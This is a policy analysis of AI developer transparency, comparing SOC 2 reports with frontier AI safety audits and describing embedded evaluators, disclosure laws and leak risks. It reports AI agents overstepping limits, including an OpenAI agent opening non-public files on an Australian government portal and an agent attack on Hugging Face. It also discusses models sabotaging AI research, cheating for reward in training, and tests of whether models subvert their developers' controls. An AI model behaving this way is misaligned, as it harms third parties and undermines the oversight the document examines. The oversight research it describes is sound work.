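| Anthropic | Both | 46 | 60% |
| Google | Both | 41 | 20% |
| Amazon | Businesses | 39 | 40% |
| OpenAI | Both | 35 | 60% |
| DeepSeek | Both | 32 | 20% |
| Meta | Consumers | 31 | 20% |
| Alibaba | Both | 26 | 0% |
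| Mistral | Both | 18 | 0% |
| Midjourney | Consumers | 14 | 0% |
| xAI | Both | 14 | 0% |

The scores apply to each company's flagship model as of May 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, and developers have released many models since. The December 2025 edition still appears to be the latest. A journal version by Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2026) covers the same edition, and Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026), which summarises a broader Stanford report on AI, also gives the 2025 figures.

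### The fall from 58 to 40

The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025 (40.69 before rounding; Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). Much of the fall has causes other than developers withholding information they used to publish.

Four companies entered the Index for the first time, and all of them scored 32 or less. Among the nine companies that appear in both editions, the average fell only from about 55 to 49. The new edition was also harder, with 55 new questions, 36 adapted ones and only nine left unchanged. For example, a company could previously earn a point for describing its model's abilities in very general terms, but now it has to list the abilities it trained for.

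Some of the decline reflects companies disclosing less. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its provider of computing power in 2024 but declined to name one in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, and its score fell by 29 points. Companies also became less willing to cooperate. In 2024, 74% of those contacted agreed to write reports, compared with 30% in 2025.

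Help Net Security's account suggests that developers aren't simply moving this information from the public to their customers, which would leave buyers no worse off. It describes organisations that can't see how a supplier trained its model or how the model works inside, and have to rely on documented behaviour, their own tests and monitoring after they start using it. The article doesn't survey what large customers receive in private, so some of them may be better informed.

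### Companies that sell to businesses publish more

The four companies that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68 points. Those that sell to both businesses and consumers averaged 30, and the two consumer companies averaged about 23. Wan and colleagues attribute the difference to buyers' needs. A company that builds a product on a model takes on some of the model's risks, so it wants to know where the training data came from and which safeguards it can use. IBM cites its openness in advertising to such buyers.

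The comparison isn't entirely fair, because all four business-facing companies wrote their own reports, which tends to raise scores. But Google, Meta and OpenAI also wrote their own and averaged only 36. The small number of companies is a bigger problem. Amazon scored about the same as Google, so the whole difference comes from IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs. Microsoft, Nvidia and Cohere, which also do much of their business with other companies, declined to take part, and their scores might have lowered the average.

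Even so, the results weaken the company's view that publication is inappropriate for a business-focused firm. The three most open developers in the Index are all business-focused, and they chose to publish what their customers wanted to know when they could have restricted it to a portal. Their example is less persuasive for the most capable models. IBM estimates that Granite 3 8B cost about $10 million to build, and it probably has less to fear from revealing how it built the model than a company that spends far more on each one.

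Writer answered every question about computing power and about how customers use its model, but earned only 40% of the points for risks. OpenAI earned 60% of those points, although its total score was half of Writer's. Business customers seem to have drawn out plenty of information about data and costs, but less about how someone like a fraudster might misuse the model. The risk score is based on only five questions, so each answer changes it by 20 percentage points.

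### No points for telling only customers

The Index researchers define transparency as public access to information, so a company earns no points for what it tells customers in confidence. In Stanford CRFM's *Amazon Transparency Report*, Amazon was asked about its web crawler and about how it pays for licensed data. It replied that it "does not disclose this information publicly", and scored zero each time. Those scores would be the same whether or not Amazon tells a large customer more.

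Explaining why information is secret usually doesn't earn a developer credit for transparency. In Stanford CRFM's *Writer Transparency Report*, Writer says it gives outsiders no access to its training data because of confidentiality, security and the proprietary nature of its models. The researchers acknowledged the explanation but awarded no point.

They make an exception for contracts with suppliers. If a newspaper licenses its archive to a developer on condition that the price stays secret, the developer can earn the point by disclosing that condition. A developer presumably couldn't claim this exception for its own portal terms, since those terms bind the customer and leave the developer free to publish.

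The Index also awarded Amazon and IBM a point for disclosing whether they give selected outsiders special access to their models, and roughly how many of those users come from universities, industry, non-profits and governments. A developer could do the same for its trust portal by publishing a list of the safety documents there and the number of customers who have opened them. It would not have to reveal what the documents say, and outsiders would at least know which ones they cannot see.

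### What the law requires to be public

A developer that wants to withdraw its system cards must also consider California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026. The act covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. When they release a new model, they must publish a transparency report on their website with basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses and any general restrictions on use.

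Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must add to their transparency reports a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. They must also publish a framework that describes how they manage such risks. The Act lets a developer include the transparency report in a system card, so a large developer that already publishes a thorough card may need to add very little.

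SB 53 allows redactions that are necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted text for five years. It could remove a prompt that defeats its safeguards, but not a poor result just because it is embarrassing. "Trade secret" can be interpreted broadly, and a reader who sees only the redacted version can't easily tell whether a developer has interpreted it too broadly. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

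New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. After amendments in 2026, it closely follows the California law, including the duty to publish and the main grounds for redaction.

European rules leave more to the developer's judgement. Under the voluntary Code of Practice, developers of the most capable models give the EU's AI Office full reports on serious risks. They publish summaries when needed to assess or reduce those risks, and may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. A developer could argue that no public summary is needed because its customers already have the details. That might be convincing for a risk that only customers can control, but hardly for fraud or weapons. Wan and colleagues note that the Code only encourages developers to consider publishing documentation about the model itself.

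The AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, whether or not they sign the Code. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, reviewed five published summaries and judged four good enough. They found none from leading developers such as OpenAI, Google and xAI. The Act gives developers extra time for older models, but not for newer ones. The European Commission couldn't impose fines until August 2026, five months after the article appeared, so companies may have become more careful since.

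| Rule | What the developer must publish | What it may remove | Is telling customers enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Basic facts about each new model; for large developers, summaries of catastrophic risk assessments and a framework | Trade secrets and material that would endanger security or public safety, among other grounds | No |
| RAISE Act, from 2027 | Much the same as SB 53 | Much the same as SB 53 | No |
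| EU Code of Practice | Summaries of the framework and risk reports, where needed to assess or reduce risks | Sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken safeguards | Only if public summaries are unnecessary |
| EU AI Act, training data | Summary of training content | Detail beyond the official template | No |

Private disclosure does satisfy the separate European duty to inform companies that build on a model. California's SB 53 also lets large developers report privately on risks from models they use internally, but those reports go to the state's emergency services office, not to customers.

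These laws would stop a large developer from replacing its system card entirely, but not from making the card much shorter. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as an attack with a biological weapon. A developer could publish a short summary of those risks and move its results on fraud, bias and invented facts to the trust portal. Cards can also shrink without a portal. Wan and colleagues point out that OpenAI's card for GPT-4 described how the company detected and punished misuse, while the card for o3 said much less about it. SB 53 was not yet in force when OpenAI released o3, and it probably wouldn't have required the missing detail unless OpenAI relied on those measures to control a catastrophic risk.

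## Whether it can replace an independent safety audit

A safety audit covers different subjects from a SOC 2 report, certificates and penetration tests. A developer that keeps publishing its system cards may still object to a safety audit, because it already pays for the others and may feel that it would be paying twice.

### What a frontier AI audit involves

In their January 2026 proposal, Brundage and colleagues define a frontier AI audit as one in which outsiders rigorously verify a leading developer's safety and security claims and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. Auditors need deep access to non-public information for both tasks. A system counts as "frontier" if it is general-purpose and no more than a year behind the best.

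Suppose a developer claims that it tested whether a new model could help with cyberattacks and found the risk low. An auditor would verify this claim by rerunning some of the tests and checking that the developer reported the results honestly. The auditor would also evaluate the developer's practice by asking whether the tests were hard enough and whether "low" was a sensible conclusion. An ISO/IEC 42001 certifier would not verify the claim or evaluate the practice.

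Brundage and colleagues want auditors to assess the whole company, because an auditor can be right about one part of it and wrong about the rest. They call this an abstraction error and give four ways it can happen:

- The auditor examines the flagship product and misses an internal model with wider permissions.
- The developer changes a filter or adds a tool after the tests, so the findings no longer describe the product.
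- A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat does harm as part of an agent that takes many steps.
- The developer protects its public API well but leaves its training machines exposed.

The last of these is a familiar problem with SOC 2 reports. It also has practical consequences, since thieves have already stolen research secrets from at least two frontier developers, according to the same paper.

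Several of the paper's authors work for METR, Apollo Research, Transluce or AIUC, organisations that could gain work or influence if such audits became normal. That is a reason to be careful with their advice on how much auditing the industry needs, but less of a reason to doubt their account of what each kind of audit can find, because they make only modest claims about the kinds that exist today.

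### Four levels of assurance

The proposal sorts audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which differ mainly in how much the auditor has to take on trust.

An AAL-1 audit covers one AI system and lasts a few weeks to a few months. The auditors can query several versions of the model through an API, switch off the filters that block dangerous requests, and read a limited set of internal documents. METR had roughly this access when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). OpenAI gave METR the final model, a "railfree" version, the model's raw reasoning, and answers to a questionnaire about risks.

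At this level, auditors take most of the company's statements at face value. They could discover that a model writes working attack code, or that the company's documents plainly contradict its policies, but not that the company had kept quiet about a second model. They would typically conclude that they found no evidence, in three weeks of testing, that the system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. Brundage and colleagues estimate that such an audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, and count METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first examples.

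An AAL-2 audit takes months and covers company practices as well as one or more systems. The auditors see some of the model's internal workings, samples of training and testing logs, records of past incidents and figures on how the company used its computing power. They interview staff in several departments and repeat some of the company's own tests. This should catch carelessness, cherry-picked results and gaps between policy and practice, but the auditors still assume that their samples are representative and that nobody is actively deceiving them. The audit might cost $1 million or more. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought it could become feasible by mid-year if auditors and developers agreed on methods and ways to protect trade secrets.

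At AAL-3, the lead auditor stays for years, has full access to every model, and may examine any decision or process. Automated monitoring would alert the auditors to changes, and they would probably notice a large training run that the company had not disclosed. The audit would still depend on the monitoring equipment working and on at least one auditor being honest and competent. Brundage and colleagues consider this level very difficult to reach today and give early 2027 as a possible date if serious investment starts soon.

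AAL-4 is for situations where the auditor must allow for a rich, determined cheat. Several independently selected teams would inspect buildings without warning, test samples of hardware for tampering and use cryptographic records to find even fairly small hidden training runs. Rival governments might want this before relying on an agreement about AI. It is not feasible now, and the paper's most optimistic estimate for when it will be is late 2027. Audits at AAL-3 or AAL-4 could cost several million dollars a year.

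Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

### How a SOC 2 report compares

| | Subject | Access | Independence | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type 2 report | Controls over the system behind named services | Records, settings and staff relevant to those controls | Licensed accountant whom the developer chooses and pays | Often six or twelve months |
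| ISO/IEC 27001 or 42001 certificate | How the organisation manages security or AI risks | Policies, records and staff | Certifier whom the developer chooses and pays | Three years, with yearly visits |
| AAL-1 | One AI system | API and some internal documents | Auditor discloses conflicts of interest | Weeks to a few months |
| AAL-2 | AI systems and company practices | Some model internals, logs, incident records, interviews | Also waiting periods for staff who change sides, and income from varied sources | Months |
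| AAL-3 | The whole company | All models, training data and decisions | Someone other than the developer pays | Several years |
| AAL-4 | The whole company, allowing for deliberate deception | Full access, with surprise inspections | Several teams, probably with government involvement | Continuous |

A SOC 2 audit covers a different subject from a safety audit, and on that subject a Type 2 audit is in some ways more demanding than AAL-1. The accountant tests samples from up to a year of records under established professional standards, while an AAL-1 team may have three weeks and must take much of what it is told on trust. Brundage and colleagues concede that some other fields would not call AAL-1 an audit. A developer with a good SOC 2 report could fairly claim that its evidence about staff logins is better than anything an AAL-1 team would produce. But a bank could read the whole report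 without learning whether the model helps people write attack code.

The SOC 2 report could still save a safety auditor some work, since a frontier AI audit also covers information security and there is no benefit in testing the same login controls twice. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the lead auditor should receive the findings of any separate security assessments and look for gaps between ordinary risks, such as stolen documents, and those specific to AI, such as poisoned training data. The developer's complaint about paying twice is therefore partly right, but it only justifies reusing the SOC 2 work within a safety audit.

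Brundage and colleagues find that conventional security auditing, including SOC 2, ISO/IEC 27001 and penetration testing, is mature and widely used. Outside checks on AI-specific security, such as protection for model weights and resistance to attacks on the model itself, are "far less developed". They estimate that specialist organisations have only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI safety evaluations. A developer can hire an experienced SOC 2 auditor fairly easily, and a bank's security team already knows how to read the report, so it is tempting for both to rely on it for questions the audit didn't cover.

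Neither SOC 2 auditors nor AI safety evaluators are fully independent of the developers they assess. The developer pays its SOC 2 auditor. METR doesn't take payment from AI companies, but it has disclosed that its access to unreleased models and free use of products give it a reason to stay on good terms with them, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. An evaluator that loses access to a leading developer can't replace it as easily as an accountant can replace a client, because there are few leading developers.

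### An OpenAI agent on an Australian government portal

On June 18, 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian government portal. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* calls this a hack and lists it among the admissions that followed the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. OpenAI's latest SOC 2 report covers the year to June 30, 2026, so the incident fell within the audited period.

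A favourable SOC 2 report is compatible with the event, as OpenAI's public description of the audit's scope shows. Someone who mistook the report for a safety audit would expect the auditor to have objected or the event not to have happened.

OpenAI says on its security page that the outside evaluation covers the infrastructure that supports its API and its business versions of ChatGPT. An auditor applying the criteria listed on OpenAI's trust portal checks whether OpenAI keeps intruders out of its own systems and protects its customers' data. In the Australian case, OpenAI's agent was the intruder, and the files belonged to someone else. That could have happened even if the second login step for OpenAI's administrators was working perfectly.

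The agent may also have been running outside the audited system. If it was part of a training run or an internal test, it probably used research machines, which the audit may have left out. The machines were more likely in scope if a customer had started the agent through the API, but the auditor would still have measured the controls against OpenAI's promises to its customers, which may not include keeping agents out of other people's websites.

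Finally, the auditor could have recorded a failed control as an exception and still given an unqualified opinion.

OpenAI doesn't state publicly whether the auditor's opinion was unqualified, whether the system included research machines, or whether the auditor tested any limits on outgoing connections. The report may or may not mention the portal. The accountants' criteria for system descriptions require management to disclose incidents that resulted from ineffective controls or that seriously broke its commitments to customers. OpenAI could leave the event out if it judged that neither condition applied. A bank with a copy can look up the system boundary and search for the word "Australia" in a few minutes, but under typical confidentiality terms it can't publish what it finds.

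A safety audit might have missed the event too. An AAL-1 team would have caught the behaviour only if it had tested a similar agent with internet access. An AAL-2 team could have found the event afterwards in incident records or interviews, but only if someone at OpenAI had noticed it. Only the continuous monitoring at AAL-3 would have had much chance of spotting it at the time, and nobody yet provides such monitoring.

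California has since sued OpenAI. ITPro reports that the state's attorney general alleges the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". No court has tested the claim yet, but if even a few of the incidents happened in the audited year, a bank has good reason to ask OpenAI which of them involved machines covered by the SOC 2 report.

### When a bank may rely on its supplier's certificates

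Financial regulators had to decide how far a certificate can replace an inspection long before banks began buying AI models. The European Union's rules on this are in the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has governed financial firms' use of technology suppliers since January 2025.

DORA sets its strictest requirements for "critical or important" functions, those whose failure would seriously damage a firm's finances, its services or its ability to comply with the law. An AI service that a bank's lending depends on might support such a function, but one that drafts its marketing copy probably wouldn't. When a service supports a critical or important function, the contract must give the bank, anyone it appoints and its supervisor unrestricted rights to inspect and audit the supplier. If an inspection would affect the rights of the supplier's other customers, the parties can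 agree on a different form of assurance.

The bank doesn't have to send inspectors every year. Technical standards under DORA let it use the supplier's certificates and audit reports where appropriate, but not as its only evidence over time. The bank must also meet several conditions, of which these matter most for a SOC 2 report:

- The audit covers the systems and key controls that the bank itself has identified.
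- The bank reads the report thoroughly, checks that it is not out of date and makes sure that later reports will cover the same controls.
- The auditor is competent, follows recognised standards and tests whether the controls work in practice.
- The bank can ask the supplier to widen the scope.
- The bank keeps the right to carry out its own audits.

A Type 2 report from a reputable firm should meet the condition about testing, while a Type 1 report can't. The bank's own right to audit is a bigger obstacle, because OpenAI's ordinary terms give customers only a narrow right to inspect the company. A German bank that used the service for a critical function would therefore need a further agreement. Large developers that want European banks as customers have a strong incentive to offer one.

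The European Banking Authority's 2019 outsourcing guidelines contain nearly the same conditions, requiring full audit rights for critical functions and leaving firms more discretion over minor ones. The American interagency guidance of 2023 is looser. It recommends that banks consider reserving a right to audit in their contracts and check whether an auditor's report fits the service they are buying, but it has no outright rule against relying on reports alone. An American bank could defend relying on a SOC 2 report for a low-risk service, but would have more trouble doing so for a service that influences every loan.

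DORA's standards and the European guidelines also allow pooled audits, in which several customers inspect a supplier together. Suppose twelve banks use the same AI service. They list the systems and controls that concern each of them, agree on a common scope, and either send a joint team or hire an auditor. All twelve get the report, but each still has to work out what the findings mean for its own use.

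Pooling would make a safety audit affordable for customers. If an AAL-1 audit cost $600,000, each of the twelve banks would pay $50,000. The banks would also choose the auditor, which would remove one of the main objections to audits that developers commission. They would still need the developer to grant access to unreleased versions and internal documents, and the financial rules don't clearly entitle them to that access.

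The financial rules are mostly about whether a bank's technology is secure and keeps working. A bank could carry out every inspection that DORA allows without checking whether the model would help someone commit fraud. DORA's conditions are still a sensible way to test the claim that a SOC 2 report can replace a safety audit. If the key control is the model's refusal to write attack code, the report fails on scope, however competent the auditor was.

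### Legal duties and the White House accord

After the White House meeting in September 2026, NPR reported that no law required outside evaluations of AI models or specified how extensive they should be. Illinois has moved towards such a requirement with SB 315. For a customer, the most important provision in any audit law is the one naming who receives the report. If an auditor reports only to the developer and a state official, a customer such as a bank sees only what one of them chooses or has to publish, which is the same information available to the public.

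The 2025 text of California's AB 1405 provides for a public list of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. The list could help a bank check the auditor named on a report, much as it can look up an accountant's licence, but it would not give the bank the report itself.

European law gives customers no special access to outside evaluations either. NPR describes the AI Act as recommending but not requiring such evaluations. Brundage and colleagues write that developers who sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice commit to independent evaluations if they can find qualified evaluators.

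In the White House accord, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia voluntarily pledged to monitor what their AI systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions. They also promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices. A developer could hardly satisfy this with an ordinary SOC 2 report, which doesn't cover those practices. But the quoted wording doesn't specify how thorough the assessment must be, so either a few days of testing through an API or a year of work on site might qualify. The promise as NPR describes it doesn't give customers a right to see the results.

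An outside evaluator may realistically get only a few days to test a model. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biology capabilities, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate GPT-6 Astra before its release, and got four. Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another evaluator, told NPR that outside testers often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a model's release.

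When evaluators do report their results, they tend to publish them. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* page lists the models it has tested for deception and sabotage, with a short account of each result. According to the page, GPT-5.3-Codex was better at sabotaging AI research than earlier models, and Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. A bank choosing between the two models would learn more about their behaviour from this free page than from either developer's SOC 2 report.

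Anthropic announced a closer arrangement in September 2026, under which evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company with access like an employee's. Accenture also has a business partnership with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to other companies. NPR notes that the companies' press releases did not address the possible conflict of interest. A bank that takes Accenture's advice on which AI to buy should at least know about both relationships.

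### OpenAI's agreements with four evaluators

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had also promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" that September. Later that month, OpenAI published four areas it wanted assessors to cover and seven principles for their work (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). It named the first four organisations on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

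| Evaluator | What it will examine | A notable limit | Do customers get more than the public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | OpenAI approves which staff it may interview | No, Apollo will publish two reports |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers | No sign of it; Goodfire will publish some findings |
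| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR's own proposal | No sign of it; METR may publish |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | It can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally | No sign of it; Transluce may publish other results |

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding good results, and it can teach the model to cheat for the reward. Alignment tests check whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

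Depending on the task, OpenAI is offering the evaluators unreleased models, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with researchers, which is far more than a SOC 2 auditor would need to see. The programme also covers more than OpenAI's earlier outside assessments, which *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) described as evaluations of frontier models, meant to confirm or add to the evidence for OpenAI's safety claims. The new evaluators will also look at how OpenAI trains its models and uses them internally.

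Apollo's part comes closest to an AAL-2 audit. Six people will work inside OpenAI for four months to check four claims:

- Training did not reward models for subverting their developers' controls.
- Demanding tests do not provoke models into doing so.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

The four claims are specific enough to be proven false, so checking them is more useful than checking a general assurance that the models are safe. The third claim might apply to the portal event, but only if the event happened during internal use and the agent was trying to get around OpenAI's controls. All four claims could still be true if an agent got into someone else's files while pursuing its task, without trying to evade those controls.

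The other engagements are narrower. Transluce has six weeks, although it and OpenAI intend a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027. METR can choose its own priorities within one training run, and a broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring depends on further agreement. The blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, but thinks Goodfire's work looks more like a specialist contract than an audit.

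thezvi also points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety policies and commitments. That is a serious omission by the standards of Brundage and colleagues, since an AAL-2 auditor would examine release checklists and decision records. Between them, OpenAI's accountants and its four evaluators could all do good work, and still nobody outside the company would have checked whether it kept its word about when to delay a dangerous model.

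Critics have focused on the evaluators' access. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the evaluators can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, argues that employees are valuable because they point out what outsiders are missing. OpenAI replies that evaluators can ask to speak to people not on the list, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

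Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, accuses the company of quietly walking back Altman's promise. OpenAI had recently fired him, so he has a grievance, but he also knows unusually well how the company deals with evaluators. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the evaluators investigate. The magazine discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the restrictions it describes are in the published terms.

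More time would help as much as more access. The outside team that investigated the Hugging Face attack spent six days on site and had so much material that it delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. It considered their judgement significantly worse than a human researcher's. Four months should let Apollo's team read more of the evidence itself.

OpenAI's protocols also cover conflicts of interest, waiting periods for staff who change employers, and disputes. Most of this would be familiar to a financial auditor. But a financial auditor would not expect the client to approve the list of interviewees, and might decline to give an opinion if that restriction kept it from getting enough evidence. Apollo will be able to state in its reports which questions it couldn't assess.

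OpenAI already had a SOC 2 report and several ISO certificates when it signed these agreements, which it links to its commitments under the White House accord. It evidently did not think its existing audits were enough to meet those commitments. A smaller developer that offers a SOC 2 report in place of a safety audit would have to explain why OpenAI needed both.

Under the proposal by Brundage and colleagues, customers would get no special access to audit findings. A company's board and senior executives would receive the full audit report, as would regulators in some cases, while outsiders, including customers, would get a summary of its scope, assurance level and conclusions. A bank that can read OpenAI's SOC 2 report through the trust portal would therefore have to wait for Apollo's findings along with everyone else. It could still ask for more when it negotiates its next contract, such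 as a briefing from the evaluator on the risks relevant to its own use.

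## What cannot be shown to customers: model weights and sensitive tests

A bank might negotiate a briefing from one of its AI developer's evaluators, but the evaluator would have to withhold some information. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some information about its safety work would help malicious actors, and that some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. The company therefore gives evaluators deep access and has them pass on evidence and conclusions.

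### Five kinds of sensitive material

| Material | Harm if it gets out | Does a summary keep the useful part? |
|---|---|---|
| Defences around model weights | A thief learns where to attack | Mostly |
| Biology and cyberattack test items | Someone learns from them how to do harm | Mostly, if it explains what the score means |
| Weaknesses not yet repaired | An attacker exploits them | Yes, if it gives their number, severity and repair dates |
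| Private test sets | Later models learn the answers | The score, but not whether the questions suit the customer |
| Training methods | A rival copies them | Often not |

No customer needs a copy of the model weights to judge a developer's security. The bank wants to know how hard the weights would be to steal, but the details that would show this (which machines hold the weights, who can log in, what sets off an alarm) would also help a thief. A developer can't make stolen weights useless by changing them, as it can with a stolen password, so it has good reason to be stricter about sharing these details than those about the rest of its security. A summary could still report that an outside team tried for four weeks to copy the weights and failed. That would give the bank most of what it needs, although it couldn't tell whether the team had tried simple methods such as bribing an engineer.

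Tests of dangerous knowledge are harder to summarise. A question about why a laboratory procedure fails can teach a reader something, and a correct answer teaches more. But a score alone is nearly useless. A model that gets 40% of the questions right may be alarming if trained biologists get 30%, but much less so if they get 90%. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, ISED, Canada's industry department, wants evaluators to state which risks they are testing for and what kind of user they have in mind, such as a typical user, a specialist or a malicious one. None of this reveals the questions. But AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, reports from a discussion of evaluations that openness about methods can make dangerous capabilities easier to replicate, and that what to share remains an open question.

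A weakness in a developer's defences is most dangerous before it is fixed. In March 2026, METR reported that a staff member had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring AI agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. In October it reported a similar three-week test at OpenAI, which it ran with someone from Redwood Research, another safety non-profit. The developer can tell customers that such vulnerabilities existed and how serious they were without revealing how to exploit them, and it can release more details after fixing them. The bank should ask for a repair date, or the developer could keep those details secret indefinitely.

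Private test sets would be worth protecting even if there were no attackers. If the bank sent the developer its 500 old credit files with the right answers, and the files ended up in the training data, the test would be ruined, because the next model might summarise those files perfectly and do no better on new ones. To reduce this risk, NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, an American government programme, tests models on data their developers have not seen, in a closed-off environment. Customers can read the scores from such a test, but they can't tell whether the questions resemble their own work. Seeing a few retired questions would help them judge this.

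A summary works worst for training methods. A person familiar with evaluators' past dealings with AI companies told Reuters that the information needed to judge a model's risk can overlap with what the companies consider crucial intellectual property, which leads to arguments and redactions. For example, rewarding a model for finishing tasks by any means could explain why it cheats, but the exact reward scheme may also be valuable to a rival. A summary could state that training did not reward cheating, but the evidence would be the reward scheme itself, so customers who can't see it have to take the statement on trust.

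### Five evaluators and a thousand customers

Brundage and colleagues point out that companies routinely show sensitive information to outsiders such as financial auditors, potential buyers and penetration testers. They suggest showing the most sensitive material in a safety audit to only part of the audit team, on site and under a restrictive confidentiality agreement. According to Reuters, the measures under discussion at AI companies in October 2026 included having employees watch embedded evaluators work and barring those evaluators from working at a second developer at the same time.

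A developer could manage this with five evaluators but hardly with a thousand customers. Some customers also train their own models. Terms like OpenAI's let customers use a report only to decide whether to buy, but an engineer who has read how a rival trains its models can't forget it, and the rival would struggle to prove where the engineer's next idea came from. Evaluators also have more to lose from a leak than customers do. If METR leaked one developer's secrets, it might never be given access by another, while a customer that leaked them would lose a supplier and could probably find a replacement.

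The number of readers matters even if every one of them is honest and careful. If each reader has a probability *p* of leaking a document, each keeps it secret with probability 1 − *p*, and all *n* readers keep it secret with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of at least one leak is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at 0.1%, it grows like this:

| Readers | Chance of at least one leak |
|---|---|
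| 5 | 0.5% |
| 12 | 1.2% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |

If each evaluator has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking, sharing with a thousand customers would be as safe as sharing with five evaluators only if each customer were about 200 times less likely to leak, a chance of 1 in 200,000.

The 0.1% is only an illustration, and the formula assumes that leaks are independent, so that one reader's leak makes another's no more or less likely. This is often false. If every customer reads the document on the same portal, a break-in would expose every copy. Delve's exposed spreadsheet was a leak of this kind, since a single mistake released links to hundreds of companies' draft reports. If either everyone leaks or no one does, the chance of a leak stays at 0.1% however many customers there are. Real customers fall between this extreme and full independence, because they share a portal but also have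 their own careless employees and insecure laptops.

The calculation also gives every reader the same probability of leaking. Evaluators may be more likely targets than most customers, because a thief knows they hold something worth stealing. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its API keys for public models earlier in the year and had later probed its public systems. It believes they reached nothing sensitive. Still, five evaluators together would be as risky as the thousand customers in the table only if each had about an 18% chance of leaking.

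If the 0.1% is a yearly figure and the material stays sensitive for ten years, the chance of a leak from five evaluators rises to almost 5%. A developer can reduce this risk by asking evaluators to destroy their copies, or by letting them read the material only on its premises.

A developer can still reasonably give a thousand customers a SOC 2 report. It should probably expect a copy to leak, but the harm would be modest. A leaked document about the defences around the model weights could do more harm. In practice, a developer can safely send a thousand customers little more than it can safely publish.

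### Different versions for different readers

To protect sensitive details, Brundage and colleagues would give the full audit report only to the developer's leaders and some regulators, and give everyone else a summary or a redacted version. A less redacted version could go to a few readers who need more detail than the public does and can protect it.

The developer could correct factual errors in the report but not influence the conclusions. Brundage and colleagues also suggest that an AI system could summarise or analyse material too sensitive to show even the auditors. That might protect the material, but the auditors would then have to check whether the AI had summarised it properly.

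The public version is much more useful if the auditor attests that it fairly represents the full one. A developer could truthfully write that its auditor "found no critical weaknesses" even if the full report described eleven serious ones. An auditor who had to sign the public version could insist that it mention them.

The leak calculation is a fair reason for grouping customers with the public. Banks might still get into the intermediate group by sharing a reader. If twelve banks appointed one specialist to read the lightly redacted report, it would have one extra reader instead of twelve. The specialist could tell each bank whether anything in the report affected its own use of the AI, provided the developer agreed to this in advance.

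### METR reads what Anthropic removed

METR has tried something close to this with Anthropic's risk reports, in which Anthropic argues that its models pose little risk of some kind of catastrophe. Anthropic publishes the reports with some passages removed, and METR reads the complete text and then publishes a review.

The first review concerned Anthropic's claim that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. METR (2025) saw drafts with and without the redactions, asked questions, and received more non-public evidence in writing and in conversation. The risk report and the review both went through several revisions as a result. METR agreed with Anthropic's assessment of the risk.

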